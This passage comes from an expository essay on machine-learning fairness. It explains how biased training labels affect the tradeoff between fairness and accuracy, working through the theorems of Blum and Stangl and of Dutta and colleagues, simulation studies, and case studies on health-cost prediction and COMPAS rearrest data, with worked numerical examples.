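Poe and El Mestari also question the intended label itself. They doubt that anyone can know what Friedler and colleagues' construct space contains, and they dismiss departures from it as "ethereal inaccuracies". They add that a decision-maker may want to predict something specific, such as loan default, instead of something abstract, such as creditworthiness. Their objection has some force for qualities like leadership potential but less for Ana, since whether she would repay is a specific fact, and lenders can learn how often people like her repay by approving some of them at random, as Monedo did.

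Their own experiment relies on the same circular standard. They generated three artificial datasets, applied standard methods for removing group differences before training, and measured "group skew", the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. In one dataset, where the groups received favourable outcomes at rates of 70 and 50 per cent, the strongest version of one method cut the skew from about 2,356 to 2.3. They took this large change to mean that the outcomes would no longer be accurate, "assuming that the original sample is representative". The datasets had no separate set of intended labels, so the experiment could not show whether a method corrected biased data or distorted sound data.

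Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, apply the dispute to European employment law and compare methods that enforce demographic parity in hiring to quotas. The European Court of Justice has repeatedly limited such preferences. In a Swedish case about a professorship, it ruled against a law that gave priority to a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over someone who would otherwise have won the post on merit. It was more accepting of a German rule that favoured equally qualified women for promotion, provided that the employer assessed each candidate individually. The court agreed that stereotypes tend to lead employers to promote men over equally qualified women.

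Whether parity resembles a quota therefore depends partly on whether the labels are right. If parity brings in applicants whom past managers wrongly marked as unsuitable, a sound assessment would have chosen them too. But if the labels were right, the employer is preferring less qualified applicants because of their group, and the comparison with quotas is apt.

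## When a fairness rule makes a classifier more accurate

Blum and Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that a fairness rule can sometimes fully correct for biased labels. Under their assumptions, a bank that trains on biased labels and requires equal opportunity on those same labels will get the Bayes optimal classifier for the intended labels. The bank doesn't need to know how often its officers were wrong or which applicants they misjudged.

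### Blum and Stangl's model

The model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. The classifier may treat the groups differently. In each group, the Bayes optimal classifier approves the same share p of people and makes mistakes at random about the same share η. (Here η is a single number below one half, unlike the η(x) of earlier sections.) These mistakes occur because the features don't fully reveal who will repay, not because of discrimination.

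The two groups therefore have equal base rates, so the model includes the equal-groups assumption. Blum and Stangl accept that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it for others, such as when two groups commit a crime at similar rates but police arrest one group for it far more often.

Discrimination can affect group B's data in two ways. It can remove people, leaving each qualified member in the data with probability β₊ and each unqualified member with probability β₋. Officers may also label a random fraction ν of the remaining qualified members as unqualified. Group A's data are accurate.

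### Training without a fairness rule

Suppose 480 people apply for loans, 360 from group A and 120 from group B, and half of each group have promising files. Let η be 1/3, so that two thirds of people with promising files would repay, as would one third of the others. The bank's best policy is to approve everyone with a promising file and reject everyone else, which is the right decision for two thirds of applicants. The data include every applicant, but the officers mark down 40 per cent of the group B members who would repay.

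| Applicants in group B | Would repay | Would not repay | Good label | Bad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with promising files | 40 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| 60 with other files | 20 | 40 | 12 | 48 |

Most of group B's promising applicants now have bad labels, so a model trained only for recorded accuracy refuses everyone in group B, as in an earlier example. With η at 1/3, this happens once ν exceeds 1/4, because fewer than 30 of the 60 promising applicants then have good labels. For other values of η, it happens when

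ν > (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η))

When η is 1/3, the model also rejects everyone in group B if the labels are right but more than half of the group's qualified members are missing from the data.

### Training with equal opportunity

Equal opportunity rules out this model, which approves two thirds of the people with good labels in group A and none of those in group B. Under the rule, if the bank refuses everyone in group B, it must also refuse everyone with a good label in group A. Refusing all of group B avoids 12 recorded errors, but refusing all of group A adds 60. The bank makes fewer recorded errors if it approves the promising applicants in both groups.

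| Classifier | Meets equal opportunity on the recorded labels | Recorded accuracy | Intended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves promising applicants in A only | no | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Approves promising applicants in both groups | yes | 65% | 66.7% |
| Refuses everyone | yes | 55% | 50% |

The fairness rule lowers recorded accuracy by 2.5 points and raises intended accuracy by about 4 points. The model trained without the rule repeats all 24 of the officers' mistakes, while the model trained with it repeats eight.

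Blum and Stangl's theorem says that training under equal opportunity recovers the Bayes optimal classifier if two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0

Their proof first shows that the Bayes optimal classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Another classifier that satisfies it may depart from the Bayes optimal one by refusing some promising applicants and approving some unpromising ones. Blum and Stangl show how to reverse both kinds of departure together, without changing the true positive rate, until only one kind is left. This never increases the recorded errors. The number of recorded errors then changes linearly with the size of the remaining departure, so the minimum must be at the Bayes optimal classifier, refusing everyone or approving everyone. The first inequality means that the Bayes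 optimal classifier has fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone, and the second that it has fewer than approving everyone.

If nobody is missing from the data, the second inequality always holds and the first simplifies to

rν < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η))

The right-hand side is the limit on ν for training without a fairness rule. With equal opportunity, the limit applies to r times ν, so when group B is a quarter of the population, the bank can tolerate four times as much marking-down. In the example, any ν below 1 would satisfy the limit. But if group B made up 70 per cent of the applicants, rν would be 0.28, above the limit of 0.25, so the best classifier under equal opportunity would refuse everyone in both groups.

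### Why random marking-down preserves the true positive rate

Equal opportunity can be measured correctly in the example even though the recorded labels are biased. Of the 60 group B members who would repay, 40 had promising files. After the officers intervened, 36 of the 60 still had good labels, and 24 of those 36 had promising files. A classifier that approves promising applicants has a true positive rate of two thirds on either set of labels, because the people who kept their good labels are a random sample of those who deserved them.

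In symbols, the rate for group B is

p(1 − η)β₊(1 − ν) / [p(1 − η)β₊(1 − ν) + (1 − p)ηβ₊(1 − ν)]

and β₊(1 − ν) cancels. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that under this kind of bias the same holds for every classifier that can't see whom the officers marked down. The classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data are therefore exactly those that satisfy it on the correct data.

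This result depends on the officers choosing at random whom to mark down. Suppose they had still marked down 24 people, but only ones with promising files. Only 16 of the 36 remaining good labels would then belong to promising applicants. The recorded true positive rate of the Bayes optimal classifier would be 44 per cent in group B and 67 per cent in group A, so equal opportunity would rule out the classifier the bank wants.

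### Why other fairness rules recover less widely

Equalised odds also compares false positive rates, which the marking-down changes. The Bayes optimal classifier approves 60 of the 180 people with bad labels in group A, or 33 per cent. In group B it approves 36 of 84, or 43 per cent, because 16 of those 36 are good risks whom the officers mislabelled. Equalised odds therefore rules out the Bayes optimal classifier. If qualified people are missing from the data but the labels are right, the people with bad labels are unaffected, and equalised odds recovers the Bayes optimal classifier under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

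Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. In Blum and Stangl's example, half of each group is qualified and the features show exactly who is, but half of group B's qualified members are missing from the data. A perfect classifier approves half of group A but only a third of the remaining group B members, which violates parity.

Blum and Stangl also call demographic parity inadequate for wrong labels, which is too sweeping. Marking people down doesn't change how many applicants have promising files. In the bank example, the Bayes optimal classifier satisfies parity because it approves half of each group, and it makes fewer recorded errors than refusing or approving everyone. Sharma and Deshpande derive exact conditions for demographic parity, which reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity when nobody is missing from the data.

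Their result for people missing from the data is also more favourable than Blum and Stangl's, apparently because they calculate approval rates over the original population rather than over those who remain in the data. A lender that keeps every application, including those without a repayment record, could do the same.

Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, which needs no fairness rule during training. The bank gives group B's good labels extra weight until they make up the same share of group B's total as good labels do of group A's. In the example, each would count as 7/3 labels, so the 24 good labels among promising applicants would count as 56 and outweigh the 36 bad ones. Among the other applicants, the 12 good labels would count as 28, still fewer than the 48 bad ones. The bank would again approve the promising applicants and reject the others.

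Reweighting can fail when the data has both missing people and wrong labels. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, but loan officers wrongly label half of group B's qualified members as unqualified, and two thirds of its unqualified members are missing from the data. A quarter of group B's remaining labels are then good, the same share as in group A, so the bank sees no gap to correct.

| Method | Qualified people missing | Qualified people marked down | Both |
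|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | can recover | can recover | can recover |
| Equalised odds | can recover | fails | fails |
| Demographic parity among people in the data | fails | can recover | fails |
| Reweighting | can recover | can recover | can fail |

### How far the result extends

Every applicant in the example has either a one in three or a two in three chance of repaying, which makes recovery much easier, as Sharma and Deshpande's proof shows. In their proof, the best fair classifier applies a separate cut-off for each group to each person's chance of a good intended label. The biased data may put a cut-off at 0.4 or 0.6 instead of one half, but the decisions stay the same because nobody's chance lies between one third and two thirds. If real applicants fall in that range, a misplaced cut-off can change the decisions about them.

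Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption in several ways. They let the chance of a mistake vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some δ below one half and the groups still have equal base rates. For any data distribution, they let the classifier abstain on people whose chance of a positive label lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity, training on the biased data recovers its decisions about everyone else. They extend the result to classifiers restricted to a particular form, if the best one is fair and remains the best under small distortions of the data. They also prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's original model.

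Bias can also act repeatedly, as when each model's output affects the next model's data. After enough rounds of being marked down, everyone in group B has almost the same chance of a good recorded label, whatever their qualifications. Sharma and Deshpande conclude that equal opportunity eventually stops recovering the Bayes optimal classifier if each round also removes some of group B's unqualified members.

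Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much data is enough. They simulated a population in which group B made up a fifth of people, removed some of group B's positive examples, and trained a simple seven-parameter model under equalised odds. The model agreed with the Bayes optimal classifier on 83.7 per cent of test cases with 300 training examples, 94.2 per cent with 3,000, and 98.2 per cent with 30,000. Even with 3,000 examples, a model trained without the fairness rule did better when no more than 20 per cent of group B's positive examples were missing.

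Recovery also failed when the groups differed. When the Bayes optimal classifier approved 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, the model trained under equalised odds agreed with it on only 42.3 per cent of group B, less than a coin toss would on average. Equal opportunity can rule out the Bayes optimal classifier even when the labels are perfect. With η at 1/3, a Bayes optimal classifier that approves two thirds of group A and one third of group B has true positive rates of 80 and 50 per cent, and equal opportunity requires these rates to be equal.

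A fairness rule can lower accuracy even when the best classifier is fair. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study training data that contain too few people from some groups but are otherwise representative. The fair classifiers are still compared by their accuracy on the skewed data, so training can miss the best one. The inequalities in Blum and Stangl's theorem exclude this possibility.

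Maity and colleagues also work out when requiring equal error rates improves accuracy. For example, an ordinary model might be wrong about 10 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority, and a fairer one about 18 per cent of each. The fairer model is more accurate overall only if the majority makes up less than 60 per cent of the population where the bank will use it. Correcting for a minority that is only slightly under-represented can therefore lower overall accuracy.

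### When one group is harder to classify

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) also argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that fairness and accuracy can agree, but for a different reason. They assume that the recorded labels are correct and that the features are less informative about the disadvantaged group. Recorded and intended accuracy are then the same, so label bias cannot be the cause of any trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

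They measure how well the features distinguish a group's qualified members from its unqualified ones, and call this separability. Their measure is Chernoff information. If P₀(x) and P₁(x) are the shares of unqualified and qualified members who have features x, it is

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

where the sum runs over all values of x and the minimum over u between 0 and 1. If the two kinds of people have identical features, the sum is 1 and C is zero. The less their features overlap, the larger C becomes. The error rate of the best classifier is at most e^(−C).

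Dutta and colleagues give an example with exam scores from two groups, in each of which half the people are qualified. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. Each group's Chernoff information is then the squared distance between its two averages divided by 8, which is 2 for group A and 9/8 for group B.

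Each group's most accurate cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B. With these cut-offs, the bank refuses 2.3 per cent of group A's qualified members and 6.7 per cent of group B's. It can achieve equal opportunity by lowering group B's cut-off to 2, but it then approves many more unqualified people.

| Group B's cut-off | Share of qualified refused | Share of unqualified approved | Error rate |
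|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2, on the "ideal" data described below | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Their first theorem generalises this. If one group has lower separability than the other, the most accurate classifiers are unfair, and any fair alternative is worse for at least one group. If separability is equal, there is no trade-off. But Dutta and colleagues define both accuracy and fairness by bounds on the error rates, and these bounds can be loose. In the example, e^(−C) is about 32 per cent for group B, although its lowest error rate is 6.7 per cent. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025), Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that equal Chernoff information therefore doesn't easily translate into a guarantee of equal opportunity or demographic parity.

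Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, developed the first method for estimating Chernoff information from real data. In their simulations, the larger the gap between the groups' Chernoff information, the more steeply accuracy fell as fairness increased. Adding random noise to everyone's features, as some privacy methods do, sometimes narrowed this gap by making both groups harder to classify. A flatter trade-off therefore doesn't necessarily benefit either group.

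### Ideal data made to fit a classifier

The second theorem of Dutta and colleagues appears to abolish the trade-off. Suppose the bank leaves group A's classifier alone and adjusts group B's until it meets equal opportunity. They prove that there is always an "ideal" distribution of group B's features for which the adjusted classifier is the most accurate possible. On this distribution, group B also has the same separability as group A.

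In the exam example, the ideal distribution lowers the average score of group B's unqualified members from 1 to 0 and leaves the qualified members' scores alone. A cut-off of 2 is then halfway between the two averages. The bank makes the same decision at every score as before, but its error rate drops from 9.1 per cent on the actual distribution to 2.3 per cent on the ideal one. In the actual population, it still approves 15.9 per cent of group B's unqualified members.

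The only change here is that unqualified people do worse, which is an odd picture of a world without discrimination. One might expect fairer schooling to raise the scores of capable people whom the old system held back. Dutta and colleagues suggest that the ideal distribution could represent people's underlying abilities, or the scores that an equally informative exam would produce, but the theorem doesn't show that it represents either.

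Being the most accurate on some possible set of data is weak evidence in a classifier's favour, because the same is true of unfair classifiers. Any classifier is perfectly accurate on data labelled with its own predictions. Similarly, if the bank raised group B's cut-off to 3, it would refuse 15.9 per cent of the group's qualified members, but that cut-off would be the most accurate one if the group's unqualified members averaged 2.

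Dutta and colleagues' requirement of equal separability excludes the cut-off of 3, but only by assuming that the groups are equally easy to classify in the ideal world. They acknowledge that several ideal distributions may exist and propose choosing the one closest to the real data. Sharma and colleagues do this with a stricter definition of an ideal distribution, under which the most accurate classifier must be exactly fair however the bank weighs the two kinds of mistake. Choosing the closest fair distribution is a reasonable way to set a target for altering data, but that distribution may not be the one that would have existed without discrimination.

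Blum and Stangl's theorem is less open to this objection. As Sharma and colleagues note, it also begins with a population on which the best classifier is fair, so fairness and accuracy agree there by assumption. But Blum and Stangl fix the intended labels and the officers' behaviour before asking which classifier the training will produce. The training can produce the wrong classifier, as it does when group B makes up 70 per cent of the applicants.

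In their third theorem, which concerns accuracy in the actual population, Dutta and colleagues prove that an additional feature raises a group's separability if and only if it provides information about the label that the existing features do not. In their example, group B's qualified members average 2 on a second exam and its unqualified members average 1. Adding this exam raises the group's Chernoff information from 9/8 to 5/4. If the bank still refuses only 2.3 per cent of the group's qualified members, its error rate for group B falls from 9.1 to 7.3 per cent.

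Cooper criticised this remedy for adding to the surveillance of disadvantaged people. Dutta and colleagues accept the criticism for data collected without consent. But they argue that job and loan applicants often want the chance to provide more information, as in an interview after a first look at a CV, and that an organisation can collect it from every group.

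## The same predictions scored against two different outcomes

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers one idealised kind of bias. To see what a fairness rule does under other kinds, researchers can train classifiers on biased labels and score the same predictions against both those labels and a better record of what the labels were meant to capture. The better record is hard to get. Some researchers take labels that they treat as correct and corrupt a copy of them. Others find a second measurement of the same people, such as exam results to compare with someone's guesses.

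### Simulated discrimination

Wick and colleagues generated artificial people whose intended labels did not depend on group membership, then changed some of those labels in a way that did. They trained an ordinary classifier on the altered labels, along with three classifiers that aimed for demographic parity:

- One added a penalty during training, equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted chance of a positive label.
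- One used "reweighing", which gives each training example a weight so that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data.
- One, a semi-supervised method, used the same penalty but calculated it on a separate set of people who had no labels.

They also trained a classifier on the intended labels, which no real developer could do, to see how well the others might have done.

Their measure of fairness was one group's approval rate divided by the other's, so 1 means parity. Instead of accuracy they used the F1 score, which for a given label is

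F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of people who correctly receive the label, FP the number who wrongly receive it, and FN the number who should have received it but didn't. Wick and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the positive and negative labels, giving more weight to the more common label. This average is often close to accuracy. In the three-classifier example, the classifier that copies the bank's records has an intended accuracy of 90 per cent and an average F1 score of 0.90 on the intended labels.

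Across ten randomly generated datasets, the fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than the ordinary one on the recorded labels. They scored higher on the intended labels, and the difference grew as Wick and colleagues added more label bias.

Wick and colleagues repeated the experiment with data on real people. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published data on people whom COMPAS had scored in a Florida county in 2013 and 2014, including whether police arrested them again within two years. Wick and colleagues treated the rearrest records as the intended labels and added label bias of their own. The groups had different rearrest rates, so the researchers also removed people from the test data until the rates matched.

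They then trained a series of classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training enforced fairness. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when their predictions were scored against the recorded labels, but more accurate when the same predictions were scored against the intended ones.

In the first experiment's artificial data, a person's other features are unrelated to their group, which makes the problem easier than usual. A developer could probably have achieved much of the same improvement by hiding group membership from the classifier, but that rarely works on real data.

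### When the groups really differ

Wick and colleagues also tested the classifiers on COMPAS data without equalising the rearrest rates, which broke the equal-groups assumption. With little label bias, fairness lowered the F1 score even on the intended labels. Once they had added enough bias, fairness raised the score again. They suggest that label bias may by then have outweighed the other differences between the groups.

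A version of the bank example has the same turning point. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B are qualified, but the officers record some of group B's qualified members as unqualified. One classifier copies the records, and another reaches parity by approving all 90 qualified people and 10 unqualified members of group B.

| Qualified members of B marked down | Recorded accuracy of parity | Intended accuracy of parity | Intended accuracy of copying the records |
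|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 85% | 95% | 90% |

Parity always produces 10 bad approvals, whereas copying the records produces one wrongful refusal for each person the officers marked down. Parity is therefore more accurate than copying once the officers have marked down more than 10 people. Copying has a recorded accuracy of 100 per cent in every row, so a bank that looked only at its own records would see the loss of accuracy from parity grow from 5 to 15 points, while the real effect went from a 5-point loss to a 5-point gain.

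The example favors parity because the bank identifies every qualified person. A cruder rule would need more label bias for its gains to equal its losses. Wick and colleagues leave practitioners to decide whether the equal-groups assumption fits their data.

### When people are missing from the training data

In another experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20 per cent and added selection bias. In the training data, they made people with positive labels less likely to belong to the disadvantaged group. They did not change the test or unlabelled data.

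The ordinary classifier learned the false link between group and label and was unfair to the disadvantaged group. The penalty method and reweighing overcorrected, approving the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than the other. Unfairness in either direction increased with selection bias and came with lower scores on both the recorded and the intended labels. The semi-supervised method stayed near parity throughout. It also scored higher than the ordinary classifier on both sets of labels, so there was no trade-off here even on the recorded labels. The ordinary classifier had maximised its accuracy on training data that differed from the test data, so it was not guaranteed to score highest on the test data.

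Favier and colleagues explained these results mathematically. Label bias doesn't affect a classifier's approval rates, so if the rates are equal across groups on the biased data, they are also equal on the correct data. Selection bias changes which people are in the data, so rates that are equal in the data may be unequal in the population.

Suppose each group has 200 people, half of them qualified, and the features show exactly who is qualified. If 50 of group B's qualified members are missing from the training data, 150 members remain, of whom 50 are qualified. To match group A's approval rate of 50 per cent, the classifier must approve 75 of the 150: the 50 qualified people and 25 of the 100 unqualified ones. In the full population, the same policy approves all 100 qualified members of group B and 25 unqualified ones, or 62.5 per cent of the group, compared with 50 per cent of group A.

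Favier and colleagues prove this in general for data that lose people depending only on their group and intended label. Writing S = 1 for people who remain in the data, and assuming that group B's qualified members are less likely to remain than its unqualified members,

Σ P(Y* = 1 | x, B) × P(x | B, S = 1) < P(Y* = 1 | B)

where the sum runs over all values of the features x. The left side is the average chance of being qualified among the members of group B in the data, and the right side is the group's true base rate. The two are equal only if the features say nothing about who is qualified. So if group A's data are complete and the groups have equal base rates, a model that estimates everyone's chances perfectly will still appear unfair in the training data, and a developer who removes this apparent unfairness makes the model worse. The semi-supervised method avoids the problem because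 it checks for parity among people whom the selection did not affect.

The ordinary classifier's score on the recorded labels also first fell and then rose as label bias increased. Moderate bias makes the labels hard to predict, since a qualified member of group B may have either label. Extreme bias makes them easy to predict again, because almost everyone in the group has a negative label and the classifier can predict those labels from group membership alone. High accuracy on the recorded labels can therefore be a sign of severe discrimination.

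Favier and colleagues also ran their own simulations, in which the features did depend on group membership, and averaged the results over ten runs. Under label bias, the best method was adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict people's group from the classifier's output and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. Under selection bias, the same method performed much worse and disadvantaged one of the groups.

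Their account of reweighing is less convincing. They say it overcorrected in Wick and colleagues' experiment, but then write that it dealt with selection bias and failed on label bias, as their theory predicts. In their own simulations, reweighing also performed poorly under selection bias. They could not explain this, but suspect that their type of classifier responds weakly to weights.

### Guessed and actual exam results

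In *Real-life Performance of Fairness Interventions* (2023), Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders got biased labels from people rather than from simulated officers who discriminate by a formula. They began with a public dataset that recorded details such as how long each student studied, how much alcohol they drank in a week and whether they passed. They then asked people to predict who had passed.

The bias in these guesses was introduced deliberately. According to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), priming the annotators with a cue that swayed their later judgements produced labels biased against male students. Each student therefore has both a label guessed by biased annotators and an actual result.

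*ABCFair* compared ten fairness methods on this dataset of 856 students. Four change the training data, five change the training process, and one sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. The researchers trained neural networks on the guesses, scored the networks' predictions against both the guesses and the actual results, and averaged the scores over five random splits of the data.

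Making the predictions fairer lowered their accuracy when they were scored against the guesses but raised it when they were scored against the actual results. The methods that scored better against the guesses did worse against the actual results.

Recorded accuracy is C + F and intended accuracy is C − F plus a constant, where C counts matches with correct labels and F counts matches with wrong ones. One method can beat another on recorded accuracy and lose on intended accuracy only if its F is larger by more than any difference in C. Since the ranking did change, the methods that seemed to achieve fairness with little loss of accuracy had done so partly by repeating more of the annotators' mistakes. A developer who chose among the methods by recorded accuracy would have picked one with lower intended accuracy.

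*ProbLog4Fairness* found a similar pattern. Its method, covered in a later section, explicitly models the bias. Standard fairness methods looked better than this method when scored on the guesses, but this method had a higher F1 score on the actual results. The gap between male and female students in its predictions was also close to the gap in the actual results, which is a more suitable target than parity if the groups really performed differently.

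The dataset is small, and only 67 girls and 82 boys failed. *ProbLog4Fairness* suggests that this may have made some of its estimates of the annotators' bias inaccurate. A ranking of ten methods based on so few failures could change with another set of students. Real people made the mistakes, but they were primed as part of an experiment, and an employer's or a lender's staff might err in other ways. The actual results may also be biased, for example if teachers graded unfairly, which is why *ABCFair* describes them as less biased rather than unbiased.

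*ABCFair* notes that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small. Its other tests used American census surveys of between 620,000 and 3.2 million people, each with one set of labels. In a task about public health insurance, a model trained without a fairness method was 78.8 per cent accurate. When the researchers required approval rates by sex, age and race to stay within 10 per cent of the average, the best method was 77.5 per cent accurate. Without a second set of labels, they could not tell whether the 1.3-point loss made the predictions worse.

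### Health costs and health needs

In health care, the same predictions can be scored against the cost of a patient's care or against how sick the patient is. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used American algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Health-care providers used it to find patients with high needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. According to Favier and colleagues' summary of the study, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this to historically lower spending on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, adds that fewer Black patients received the support they needed as a result.

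The cost records could all be correct. An insurer planning its budget would be right to use cost as the label. The same records become biased labels when a hospital uses them to decide who needs care.

The finding implies that a fairer rule would also have predicted need more accurately, at least for patients near the cut-off. Suppose a care programme has one place left and must choose between a white patient with predicted costs of $10,000 and three chronic illnesses, and a Black patient with predicted costs of $9,900 and four. A rule that admits more Black patients in such cases would look less accurate if the hospital scored it on cost and more accurate if it scored it on need. Admitting more Black patients would keep improving accuracy on need until those admitted were no sicker than the white patients turned away.

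A hospital could still waste the opportunity by admitting the wrong people. Favier and colleagues use this case to warn that equalising the groups' rates is not enough to undo label bias, because the labels of the right patients have to change. Need is also hard to measure. Counting diagnoses, for example, misses illnesses that no doctor has found, which may be more common among patients who receive less care.

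### COMPAS scores and rearrests

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply the argument to COMPAS in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They contend that a fairer version would be no less accurate about what courts want to know. Their evidence involves two outcomes, neither of which is whether someone committed a crime.

The first outcome is COMPAS's own rating. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai divided 60,789 COMPAS scores into high and low risk and trained models to predict the rating from a person's details, so accuracy in this test means agreement with COMPAS. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in an ordinary model's predictions. The model amplified the disparity in its training data, as accurate models sometimes do when the labels are biased.

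The second outcome comes from a two-year follow-up of 6,216 people and records whether each of them reoffended. The follow-up counts people as reoffending if police arrested them again, so this outcome is also a police record. The accuracies on rearrest in this table come from Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's counts of right and wrong predictions for 1,244 people.

| Fairness rule | Scored against | Accuracy for Black defendants, before and after | Accuracy for others, before and after |
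|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | COMPAS rating | 76.0% and 52.5% | 81.9% and 78.2% |
| Demographic parity | Rearrest | 72.6% and 59.4% | 75.8% and 72.4% |
| Equalised odds | COMPAS rating | 73.8% and 69.2% | 80.4% and 81.7% |
| Equalised odds | Rearrest | 74.6% and 74.2% | 78.5% and 77.5% |

For Black defendants, demographic parity lowers accuracy by 23.5 points when predictions are scored against the COMPAS rating and by 13.2 points when they are scored against rearrest. Equalised odds lowers it by 4.5 points against the rating and 0.3 against rearrest. So a large part of the apparent loss of accuracy came from disagreeing with COMPAS, although the comparison is rough because the two tests may not cover the same people.

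The two fairness rules gave very different results on rearrest, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe them as equivalent. Equalised odds barely reduced accuracy, and it narrowed the racial gap in one kind of error. Among people whom police did not rearrest, the ordinary model rated 27 per cent of Black defendants and 10 per cent of others as high risk, while the equalised-odds model rated 8 and 3 per cent that way. That model still fell short of equalised odds on the rearrest records, because among people who were rearrested it rated 51 per cent of Black defendants and 72 per cent of others as low risk.

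Demographic parity still lowered overall accuracy considerably, from 74.2 per cent for the ordinary model to 65.9 per cent. The parity model equalised the groups by calling nearly everyone low risk. It rated only 23 of the 1,244 people as high risk, compared with 300 for the ordinary model. Its accuracy was little better than the 64.5 per cent that the court could achieve without a model by calling everyone low risk.

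Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is itself a biased measure of crime, so predicting rearrest less accurately need not mean predicting reoffending less accurately. They also argue that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased should expect a fairness rule not to reduce accuracy about reoffending. This doesn't follow, because a rule can lower accuracy without correcting the mistakes in the labels.

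Their conclusion requires that police rearrested some people who had committed no new offence. Under demographic parity, 204 fewer Black defendants were rated high-risk. Police rearrested 143 of those 204 and did not rearrest the other 61. For the parity model to be at least as accurate about reoffending as the ordinary one, at least 102 of the 204 must have committed no new offence. Even if none of the 61 offended, at least 41 of the 143 people rearrested, or 29 per cent, must have committed no new offence.

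Most of the evidence of bias that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite suggests instead that police miss a larger share of offenders in other groups than of Black offenders. For example, Black people account for 29 per cent of American drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. If so, many of the wrong labels belong to people who offended and escaped arrest. The parity model repeated even more of these wrong labels than the ordinary model did, because it gave a low-risk rating to 800 of the 803 people whom police did not rearrest, compared with 713 for the ordinary model.

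Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's better argument is that courts deciding on bail or parole are supposed to consider the risk of violence, while a rearrest can be for any misdemeanour or felony. If most of the 143 rearrests were for lesser offences, the parity model could be more accurate at predicting violence. But when violence is rare, a court that calls everyone low risk will also be right most of the time, so greater accuracy would not show that the model can identify dangerous people.

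Their article acknowledges that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Its results are good evidence that the amount of accuracy lost to fairness depends on the outcome used to measure accuracy, but they don't show whether a fairer COMPAS would predict crime as well as the present one.

The article also draws on a mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which used American applications from 2019. A fairness rule reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points and raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

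Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the outcome in that study as similarity to people who repaid their loans, but the data record whether lenders approved each application. A predicted approval therefore counted as a mistake whenever a lender had refused the applicant. Some of the refused applicants might have repaid, but only repayment records could show which ones. The same confusion between refusal and default affects Cooper and Abrams's redlining example.

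### The cost to public safety

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai were responding in part to *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), by Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and three co-authors. That paper describes the loss from fairness as an increase in crime. In a passage Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, a court that satisfies common definitions of fairness "must in theory sacrifice some degree of public safety".

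The inequality from the first section also holds when accuracy is replaced by the amount of crime prevented. If a court can detain a fixed number of people, it prevents the most crime by detaining those with the highest risk, using one cut-off for everyone. A fairness rule that changes who is detained has to release someone with a higher risk and detain someone with a lower one.

Corbett-Davies and his co-authors acknowledged that arrest data are biased. This bias matters a great deal for the estimate, because the inequality guarantees a worse result only for the outcome the court has measured. Suppose police catch 80 per cent of Black offenders and 50 per cent of white offenders. A Black defendant with a 40 per cent chance of rearrest then has a 50 per cent chance of offending, and a white defendant with a 30 per cent chance of rearrest has a 60 per cent chance of offending. If a fairness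 rule makes the court release the Black defendant and detain the white defendant, expected rearrests rise by 0.1 and expected offences fall by 0.1.

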